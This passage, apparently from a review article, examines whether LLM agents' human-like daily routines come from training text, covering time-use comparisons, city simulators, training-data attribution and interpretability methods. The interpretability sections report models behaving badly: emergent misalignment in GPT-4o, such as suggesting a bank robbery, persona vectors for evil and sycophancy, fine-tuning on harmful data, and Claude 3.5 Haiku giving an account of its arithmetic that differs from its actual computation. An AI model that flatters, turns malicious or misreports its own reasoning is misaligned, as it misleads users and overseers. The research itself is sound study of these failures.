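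The word "typical" also affects the comparison, because a survey diary covers one actual day. At least a quarter of the respondents did no work on the day they recorded, but a typical day for someone with a job includes work. This difference may partly explain why the models' answers clustered at a few values, such as whole numbers of hours, while people's answers varied widely.

Qi and colleagues also gave two of the models relevant passages from research papers. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity to the survey rose from 0.276 to 0.741, so it could use facts about married life when they were in the prompt. DeepSeek's similarity fell from 0.704 to −0.015.

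### Passing the time in a room

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-4o more freedom. They asked 176 people to imagine being in a room with 25 or 32 household items and using them to pass the time. The room also contained another person for some participants and a mannequin for others. Each participant invented at least three activities and wrote a description, a goal and a scoring system for each.

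GPT-4o did the same task under two conditions. In one it had only the instructions, and in the other it also had a real participant's results from questionnaires about personal values and thinking style.

| Share of activities | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For several people, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

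When GPT-4o was given a person's values in the prompt, 74% of the activities it invented were mental or artistic. The values did not make it choose as that person might. People who valued openness to change invented activities that independent raters found more novel and fun, but GPT-4o's activities did not follow this pattern. Overall, the raters found its activities more novel, fun and mentally demanding than people's, and less physical.

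Reporting bias could explain the missing household activities, since people seldom write about something as dull as resting on a sofa. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training may also discourage a model from proposing that someone rest or clean, because it rewards answers that people find helpful or engaging. They tested GPT-4o only after post-training, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

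The form required a goal and a scoring system, which probably favoured games over naps. But people filled in the same form, and almost a third of their activities were still restful or domestic, so the form can't explain the whole difference unless GPT-4o followed it more literally. GPT-4o may also have treated the instructions as a request for good ideas, because it was trained as an assistant, while paid participants who had to produce three activities may have written down whatever came to mind.

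Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and all the others in these two studies, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with the leading models of late 2026. More recent comparisons of whole days come mainly from city simulators. Their designers want realistic traffic and crowds, so they often supply the agents' timetables themselves.

### Cities that run on survey data

*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 196,608 residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan. Calling a language model for every decision would take about 19 million calls per simulated day, so the designers had a model rate possible activities in advance for different types of people. The model also rated outlines for the order of a day's activities, six for weekdays and six for weekends, which the designers had written. During the simulation, the program picks from the rated options at random, with higher-rated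 ones more likely.

A resident might go to the gym after work because of the ratings, but the program draws the start time and length of the visit from Japan's national time-use survey. Li and colleagues say this prevents the unrealistic timings common when a language model writes the whole schedule. The program has to use how often people start an activity at a given time, rather than how many are doing it, because at three in the morning, for example, nearly everyone is asleep but hardly anyone is just going to bed.

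Other designers supply the habits as well as the timing. For *Large Language Models as Urban Residents*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 with summaries of real people's check-ins in Tokyo, including their usual commuting distance and most visited locations. The model wrote ten possible descriptions of each person's habits, and the program kept the one that best distinguished that person's movements from other people's. If the resulting agent goes to the same burger shop every weekday morning, the habit probably comes from the check-ins.

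A third approach is to let the model plan the day and then correct it. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to simulate 3,000 residents of Tokyo. After a trial run, another model compared the residents' behaviour with real population statistics and proposed changes for particular groups, such as getting up later or going out less. A model then turned each proposal into a short instruction for the agents' prompts. The program rejected instructions that contained clock times or words like "always", so agents could still respond to circumstances. It tested changes on 500 agents for up to 20 rounds and copied the best instructions to similar residents.

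With these corrections, the residents' use of time differed from the national survey by only 0.0016 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical. Without them, the difference was 0.066, about 40 times as large. The low figure shows that the corrections worked, but it is little evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini had learned about life in Tokyo. The higher figure is better evidence of that, although even the uncorrected agents had characters based on survey data and a program that scheduled sleep and work before anything else.

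The corrections made much less difference to how human the residents seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 rated the human-likeness of their daily activities 4.56 on average with the corrections and 4.43 without. So individual days can seem convincing even when the population as a whole spends its time unrealistically. Bougie and colleagues call it "plausible" that the model learned its patterns from text about daily life, but they did not test this.

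The correlation of 0.912 in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* also needs careful interpretation, because each of those agents had a typical schedule for its demographic group in memory, taken from the American Time Use Survey, and was told to follow it unless something gave it a reason to change. The paper calls the comparison with normal days a reconstruction test. The agents without schedules chose activities according to needs such as hunger and energy. Even those with jobs spent much of the day eating, sleeping and meeting other biological needs, and almost no time working, rather like D2A's Alice. This failure probably reflects the needs written into the program at least as much as the model.

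The same paper has a stricter test, based on a survey of 603 people during a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024, which the researchers did not use to set up the agents. The correlation with people's activities during the heatwave was 0.836 for agents with schedules and 0.349 for those without. However, a day in a heatwave is still mostly an ordinary day, so the schedules probably account for much of this match.

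The change in behaviour from normal days to hot ones is a better measure of what the model added. Agents with schedules changed 46.4% as much as people did, and the other agents changed 20.6% as much. The figure for people is uncertain because it seems to compare a national survey of normal days with a local survey of hot ones, so some of the apparent response to heat may be a difference between the two surveys.

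Calibration cannot explain why agents' days match real ones if the agents were given no timetable to copy. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) created imaginary residents of Connecticut from census and land-use data and had Llama 3 write a day's travel for each. They did not tell the model which state it was or give it any travel surveys. They compared each diary with those of similar people in a real Connecticut survey. Llama 3's diaries had an average realism score of 0.692, slightly above the 0.628 of conventional statistical models fitted to that same survey.

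Llama 3 was better than the conventional models at predicting why people travelled, but worse at predicting how many trips they made and how long activities lasted. This is some of the better evidence that language models learn real routines in training, since Llama 3 had no local diaries to imitate. The pattern also fits reporting bias, because people who write about going to the dentist rarely mention how many minutes it took. But language models often handle numbers badly, so the errors in duration may not come from gaps in the training text.

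### Why the housework is missing

Suppose an agent's day contains less housework than a real person's. Biased text could cause this, but so could post-training, stereotyping or the prompt. Each would leave different signs:

| Possible cause | How the housework goes missing | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased text | People seldom write about it | A model with only pretraining leaves it out too, along with other things people seldom write about |
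| Post-training | Developers reward livelier answers | The model includes housework before post-training and drops it afterwards |
| Stereotyping | The model gives everyone in a group a similar day, built around work and leisure | Days vary much less within each group than real people's do |
| Prompt | The question suggests happiness, games or good ideas | Asking the model to fill in yesterday's diary brings the housework back |

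Models may learn stereotypes from their training text, and post-training may strengthen them by making answers less varied. Qi and colleagues found signs of stereotyping in the similar schedules that models often gave to people of different races and marital statuses. But neither they nor Lu and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Soligo and colleagues used that comparison to trace Gemma's expressions of frustration, and the same method would work for household chores.

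The versions of the corpus explanation also differ in how much housework they predict agents will omit. A model that copies passages or follows scripts should omit most of the housework that writers leave out. A model that simulates a character might have the character clean the kitchen because it is dirty, even if few stories describe anyone doing so.

No study seems to have measured the days described in text, the days people live and the days agents produce together. Shwartz and Choi come closest, but they studied single actions instead of whole days, and their models filled in blanks instead of acting as agents. A full comparison would require sorting the activities in a sample of training text into the categories of a time-use survey, then having models fill in the same survey before and after post-training. One difficulty is that the amount of text about an activity doesn't show how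 long it took, since a novelist can write thirty pages about a dinner and half a sentence about a month of commuting.

The analysis could also go wrong. It would be natural to check whether agents have too little of an activity wherever the text does, by subtracting the real share of time from both the agents' share and the text's share. But subtracting the same number from both makes the results tend to rise and fall together, even if the text had no influence on the agents. It would be better to predict the agents' share from both of the others:

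agents' share = a + b × written share + c × lived share

If b were large, agents would be following the writing even where it differs from life. If b were close to zero and c were large, they would be following how people actually live. Even that might not count against the corpus explanation, because training text also includes published results from time-use surveys. A model could give an agent a realistic amount of housework because it had learned the official averages.

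## Tracing a behaviour back to training documents

If a model learned from text to stop for lunch, researchers should be able to find some of that text and show that the model behaves differently without it. This would be more direct evidence for the corpus explanation than a resemblance between agents' days and days described in text. The methods for finding such text, known as training data attribution, require the training text, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its OLMo models.

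### Searching for the same words

The simplest approach is to search the corpus for the words the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text, from pretraining to post-training. It uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so it can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, keeps the most unusual ones and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words, gives rare words more weight and ignores word order. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

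In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in Hobbit fan fiction, where OLMo may have learned them. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. If thousands of documents contain "she stopped for lunch at noon", the tool shows ten at random, and an agent would probably have written the sentence even if those ten had not been in its training data.

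A search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with altered names. Each altered name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's. A search could fail in the same way if Eddy Lin's walk at 4:05 came from a story about someone called Tom.

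The matching text may also fall mostly outside the decision being traced. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the technique to moral judgments by an OLMo model and found little copied text overall. Of the copied words, 86% were in the model's reasoning before it answered, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are presumably short, so their share would be small in any case. The same imbalance would arise in tracing an agent's daily routine, because a long explanation of why it needs a break contains far more text to match than the decision to take one.

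Text search is therefore best suited to testing the copying version of the corpus explanation. A script that a model learned from a thousand diaries may not share a sentence with any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even when a search finds matches, they don't explain how the model combined information from several sources.

### What would change without a document

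The direct way to find out whether a document taught a model something is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the two versions. OLMo's training text has 3.2 billion documents, so nobody can do this for each one. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of deleting a document without retraining the model.

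Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(z) be its loss on a document z. Training on n documents looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Each document's gradient, ∇L(z), gives how fast the loss on that document rises as each parameter increases. At the lowest point these gradients average to zero, because any small change that lowers the loss on some documents raises it by the same total amount on others.

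Deleting z upsets this balance by (1/n) × ∇L(z), and the parameters move until the remaining documents balance again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. In a sharply curved direction, a small move is enough to restore the balance. In a flat one, the parameters move a long way. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian takes this into account:

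shift in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last step is to work out what this shift does to the output in question, q, such as a sentence about lunch. The gradient of the output's loss, ∇L(q), gives the effect of each parameter on that loss, so multiplying the two gives

rise in L(q) if z is deleted ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means the output would be less likely without the document. The ᵀ means the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

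*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that this works for language models. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which makes the estimate meaningless unless researchers adjust the Hessian. The usual adjustments change what the formula measures. Random differences between training runs can also be larger than the effect of one document.

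### A thousand lunches

Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 documents that each mention what somebody did at noon. The person has lunch in 1,000 of them and keeps working in the other 1,000. A very simple model has only one parameter, p, the probability of lunch at noon. Training sets p to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 on the word "lunch".

In this model the gradient for "lunch" is −1/p, or −2, both for the output and for each lunch document. The Hessian is 4. Deleting one lunch document should therefore raise the loss by (1/2000) × (−2) × (1/4) × (−2) = 0.0005. Retraining on the remaining documents gives p = 999/1999, and the loss does rise by 0.0005. The estimate is much worse for large groups of documents:

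| Lunch documents deleted | Chance of lunch, from adding up the estimates | Chance of lunch after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.975% | 49.975% |
| 500 | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 30.3% | 0% |

Each estimate assumes that the other 999 lunch documents are still there, so the sum of the estimates doesn't account for the documents' ability to replace one another. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* about real models, where the sum of the documents' scores is not the same as the effect of the whole group.

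All the lunch documents in the example also have the same score, so a list of the ten most influential would be arbitrary. A real network trained without any of the 1,000 documents would still predict some lunches, because it would also learn when people eat from sentences like one about a crowded canteen at midday. Low scores for individual documents therefore wouldn't count against the corpus explanation, since the script version of it predicts them.

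### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is too large for any computer to store or invert. The crudest solution is to leave out the Hessian and compare the two gradients directly, which Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim. K-FAC and TrackStar are more careful approximations.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within each layer, it replaces that layer's part of the Hessian, a large table of curvatures, with two smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 17.6 trillion entries. The two smaller tables have fewer than 18 million in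 total. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects some of the resulting error but requires another pass through the text, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that it hardly changed the rankings.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar to search a whole pretraining corpus. It compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers using random combinations of the original entries, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. It estimates curvature from how these compressed gradients vary. It also reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, so that a document doesn't rank highly just for resembling the question template. It scales all gradients to the same length, because otherwise a few documents with very large gradients would rank highly for every query.

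The number of candidates greatly affects how well tracing works. Chang and colleagues tested an earlier method, TRAK, on finding the sentence that supports a fact. It scored 0.401 among about 300 candidates and 0.001 among 19.6 million, where 1 means always ranking a correct sentence first.

The team then used TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model with 160 billion tokens of training text. BM25 was still better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. The team measured this effect by training the model for one more step on a passage and checking whether the answer became more likely. Many of the passages that affected the answer didn't state the fact, but strengthened the model's general expectations about names or the kind of answer to give.

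### From first attempts to a controlled test

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They used EK-FAC to trace role-playing responses and answers to factual, mathematical and programming questions. Role-playing is the closest of these to an agent acting as if it takes lunch breaks. But the team studied models that had only been pretrained, and cautions that the results explain how a response became available to the model, not why a finished assistant gave it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the calculation to models that have been both pretrained and fine-tuned.

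*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applies EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and argues that models learn to reason from texts that demonstrate procedures. A morning routine is also a kind of procedure, so models may learn scripts in the same way. For factual questions, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

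Such a figure is hard to judge without knowing which documents the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore designed a test to find out. They removed sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern, from a corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another, with the same random starting numbers, on what was left. If only the first model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one, it had probably learned to do so from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

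The models were of the GPT-2 type, and the team trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, the methods ranked about five million sentences. Since a sentence can rank highly for irrelevant reasons, the team used a contrast:

contrast(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect one

For example, a training sentence about injuries supports "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so its contrast is close to zero, whereas a sentence that links "boy" with "himself" should have a high contrast. The table gives the results for the largest models. The last column is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property, ranked by K-FAC for grammar and by the best method for facts.

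| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
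| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | at most 26% |

Even 26% is far better than chance, because very few of the five million sentences mention both halves of a given fact. But the best result, 86%, is for a pattern that the second model learned almost as well without the filtered sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples. They measured the 86% only on the 69 out of 1,000 queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

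BM25, a simple word search, was a strong competitor to the influence methods. It scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", presumably because the two sentences differ only in that word. It did about as well as the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" and worse on everything else. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest.

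Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" supports "The boy hurt himself" because it links "boy" with a masculine word. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were of little use, including fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly because scaling gradients to the same length favours very short sentences.

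The models were small by current standards, and the team trained only one for each amount of text, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. Still, the test suggests that if someone traced an agent's lunch break back to training documents, many of the top-ranked texts would probably be about noon, sandwiches or offices. A reader would then have to decide whether those texts had taught the model to stop for lunch.

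### Asking about a trait

Tracing a single sentence back to training documents is an awkward way to find the source of a habit. If an agent writes "I'll grab a sandwich before the budget meeting", an influence function may return documents about budgets rather than daily routines. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) avoid this by tracing a trait, represented by a direction in the model's activations such as a persona vector. In the influence formula, they replace the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of how strongly the trait is active.

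In one example, a model recommended buying a weapon to take revenge, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The ordinary influence function picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence picked out examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which are closer to what was wrong with the answer.

To test the method, Kowal and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, then trained again without the top ones. This reduced the trait more when they ranked the examples with Concept Influence than with an ordinary influence function. Training on only the top examples strengthened the trait. With insecure code, the evil score rose from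 about 1 out of 100 for the full set to roughly ten times that for the most influential part.

A faster method, which uses no gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the trait, did surprisingly well. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real collection of assistant conversations, it picked out a safe 5% of the data. Training on that 5% taught the model to follow instructions as well as training on the full set did, and gave it an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed on mathematical mistakes, which made the model more evil without looking evil. At these speeds, checking all 3.2 billion OLMo documents on one such machine would take about six years with the faster method and well over a century with Concept Influence.

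For daily routines, a researcher could ask which documents strengthen a direction for hunger or taking a break, whatever words the agent uses. The researcher would first have to find that direction and show that it affects the agent's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues also worked with small sets of examples, many of which other researchers had written to be harmful, whereas mentions of lunch breaks are scattered through a pretraining corpus.

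### Tracing a component

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced parts of the network, rather than its outputs, to training documents. They studied induction heads, components that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to follow. They restricted the influence formula to one head's parameters and replaced the output's loss with a measure of how well that head completes repeated patterns.

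They then checked the rankings by retraining four small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential passages, which made up at most 10% of the text in the period when induction heads form, delayed the heads or weakened them. Repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Doing either with random passages had little effect. The most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code or the same few letters over and over.

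Even so, the models with and without these passages ended up with induction heads of similar strength. When the team ignored a random 95% of the passages during this period, the heads still developed. Chen and colleagues conclude that particular passages affect how quickly the heads form, but that their eventual formation is a "collective property" of the text as a whole. Similarly, almost any one of the thousand lunch documents could be removed, but not the whole group.

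Induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, may also contribute to routines directly. If an agent's memory contains yesterday's schedule, with lunch after the morning's emails, they would make lunch more likely after today's emails. No one seems to have tested this in agents. If this is right, some of an agent's regularity comes from pretraining text that has nothing to do with human life. The corpus would still be the cause of that part, but the corpus explanation would be wrong about it.

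### When deleting the documents does little

Deleting the top-ranked text doesn't always have the clear effects it had in the experiments by Kowal and by Chen. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples used for further training in four open models, looking for those that affect whether a model admits it can't answer a question. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples.

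So the scores identified useful places to intervene but didn't predict the effect of deletion. The data may explain the difference from Kowal's result. Half of Kowal's examples were harmful, so removing the worst left the model with much less to learn harm from. Luo and colleagues used more ordinary training data, in which other examples could presumably make up for the deleted ones.

Toxic language is a closer comparison for routines because it is widespread in web text. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and others that traced toxicity in a small model trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Targeting the particular words responsible, instead of whole documents, reduced toxicity by a factor of four to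 ten. The most influential text about lunch may likewise be a few words in a document about something else.

Different methods also pick out different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods of the same type, but poorly between methods of different types. A story about an office lunch that ranks first by one method may therefore rank much lower by another.

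### Tracing a lunch break

Sindlinger and colleagues' test requires that particular training examples carry the property and that filtering can separate it from the rest of the corpus. Even the facts in their study met these requirements poorly, since filtering out the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Daily life doesn't meet either of them. A program can delete every sentence containing the word "lunch", but it would miss "the canteen was full by half past twelve" and a sign reading "back at two". Deleting everything that reveals when people eat, sleep or work would remove much of the fiction, many of the letters and a good part of the news. A model trained on the remaining text would differ in so many other ways that, even if it no longer acted as if it took lunch breaks, this would be weak evidence of what had caused the behaviour.

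The habit doesn't come from any particular document either, so in this respect it is probably more like a writing style than a fact. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared styles and facts by measuring how much one more training step on the top-ranked passages changed the probability of a generated text. For factual text from a model trained on Wikipedia, the top passage alone changed it by 134% and the top 20 together by 77%. For text in an author's style, the top passage changed it by 98% and the top 20 by 471%, which suggests that many passages contribute to a style. However, the collection of books was tiny, and even random passages changed the probability by over 40%.

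A usable test would have to start with a narrower behaviour than a whole daily routine. Elevenses, a British mid-morning snack, would be a reasonable choice because it has a distinctive name and relatively few documents mention it. Researchers could filter those documents out of an open corpus, train matched models with and without them, and check that only the model trained with them includes elevenses in an English shopkeeper's day. If attribution methods couldn't find the elevenses documents, there would be little reason to trust them on lunch, which many more documents mention.

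The query should include the full prompt and what the agent wrote, but researchers should compute the loss only on the agent's words. Otherwise the calculation would also trace the character description and date in the prompt. The prompt shouldn't mention food, and researchers should average the results over many characters and phrasings so that they don't depend on a single example.

Researchers could check whether an influence function responds to more than shared vocabulary by comparing two sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "At eleven she had tea and at one she had lunch" and "At one she had tea and at eleven she had lunch". BM25 ignores word order, so it would give both sentences the same score. If the influence function consistently linked the first sentence more strongly than the second to documents with meals in the usual order, shared vocabulary couldn't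 be the reason.

BM25 would still be a useful baseline for the first sentence on its own, since a compute-intensive method isn't worth using if it does no better than word search. The researchers should also include a second attribution method of a different type and a random set of documents of similar length and genre. They would then delete each method's top-ranked documents, retrain several times to allow for chance, and compare how often the agent stops at eleven.

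The kinds of documents at the top of the list would matter as much as the method's score. Diaries and novels would support the corpus explanation. Opening hours, calendar templates and logs of scheduled computer jobs would suggest that the agent learned its timetable from text, but not mainly from descriptions of how people live. With an OLMo model, researchers could also search the 1.7 million post-training documents. These are only about 0.05% of all the documents, so if they filled half of the top places, post-training would be a likely cause of the break.

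## Reading and altering the model's internal states

An agent that stops for lunch will usually give a reason if asked, but that reason may have little to do with what caused the break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) describes an example from arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its training text contains many explanations of that method but none of what happens inside Claude. An agent that attributes its lunch break to hunger may likewise be giving the reason a person would give.

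A wrong answer may not reveal its cause either. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, the same model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the model had lost track of the facts, guessed, or withheld the right answer.

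The researchers found the cause in the model's features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and this interaction reduced the network's attention to the correct option. Counteracting that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. In principle, researchers could study an agent's lunch break the same way, by finding the pattern behind it, changing that pattern and seeing whether the agent keeps working.

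### Finding a direction

As a network processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers for every word piece. These numbers are the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. To build a probe for tiredness, researchers would run the model on passages with tired and rested narrators and record the activations at one layer. They would then choose a weight for each number so that the following probability is high for the tired narrators and low for the others:

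probability of "tired" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier that identified the kind of author in Andreas's invented encyclopedia was a probe. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. It may also detect the wrong thing, such as evening scenes instead of tiredness, because tired narrators often appear in evening scenes.

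Steering tests whether a pattern affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model is running. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to do this for character traits. An automated program takes a description of a trait and writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it. Researchers average the activations over the replies that show the trait, then subtract the average over the replies that don't. They can add the resulting persona vector to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait.

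Suppose a tiny network has only three numbers in its activation. The average is (4, 2, 5) when it writes as a tired character and (1, 2, 1) when it writes as a rested one, so the vector for tiredness is (3, 0, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying an activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results measures how much tiredness it contains. The tired average scores 6.4 and the rested average 1.4. If the activation is (2, 5, 1) while an agent is deciding what to do next, researchers could change it like this:

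| Change | New activation | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Add half the vector | (3.5, 5, 3) | 4.5 |
| Subtract half the vector | (0.5, 5, −1) | −0.5 |
| Remove all tiredness | (0.8, 5, −0.6) | 0.0 |

The second number never changes, because tired and rested characters don't differ in it. The last two changes take the agent well below the average rested character, possibly into a state that the network never reaches on its own. That may be one reason steering can damage a model.

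Anthropic's researchers tried the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector for evil made the models write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The evil vector also tended to become active just before the model began an evil reply, so its activity could be used to predict such replies. When a model had picked up a bad trait in training, subtracting that trait's vector removed the trait but also lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge.

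*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work that extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five personality trait, ten in all, and found that they can be combined. Researchers could therefore make a character both tired and conscientious and see which has more influence on whether it takes a break.

The recipe finds a trait in a finished model, so it doesn't show whether the trait came from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector breaks down into more specific features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and that each of these is also active on pretraining text that illustrates it. They also report that the same vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training brings out the trait, which suggests that further training used concepts the models already had. A vector for tiredness might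 break down similarly, perhaps into yawning, late nights and long shifts.

### The toxic persona

Breaking a vector down like this requires a list of features to break it into. Researchers usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that they train on the first network's activations. It turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

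rebuilt activation = constant + Σ (strength of feature × direction of feature)

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately from only a few features at a time. Suppose it has learned a direction for tiredness, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and one for offices, (0, 1, 0), and the constant is zero. It could rebuild the activation (2, 5, 1) as 2 × tiredness + 5 × offices, which gives (1.2, 5, 1.6). The difference is an error that the two features don't explain. Researchers, or another language model, name each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

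Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice. In one case, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. The team ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly made it malicious while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. Steering against these features also made the malicious models less malicious.

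The most effective feature, which the OpenAI team calls the toxic persona, is most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) prints some of these passages. In one, two German airmen joke about their attacks in the Second World War. In another, from Harry Potter fan fiction, a young woman plots to trick Harry into marrying her. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

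The toxic persona is some of the most direct evidence that a model can act on something it learned from stories and quotations. The harmful training strengthened a feature for villains, even though it contained car advice and computer code rather than villains. But the method favoured this kind of result, because Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, where they expected the important concepts to have formed. It could hardly have found a concept that first appeared in later training.

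The toxic persona feature also didn't account for all of the behaviour. Steering towards it led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which other features could produce. Steering against it almost eliminated malicious answers from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. Agents' human-like routines are at least as varied, so a feature that makes an agent stop for lunch might not affect when it says goodnight.

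The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no malicious answers in tests. A feature for tiredness might similarly become more active well before an agent takes a break, so a developer could notice a routine forming during training.

### A birthplace in São Paulo

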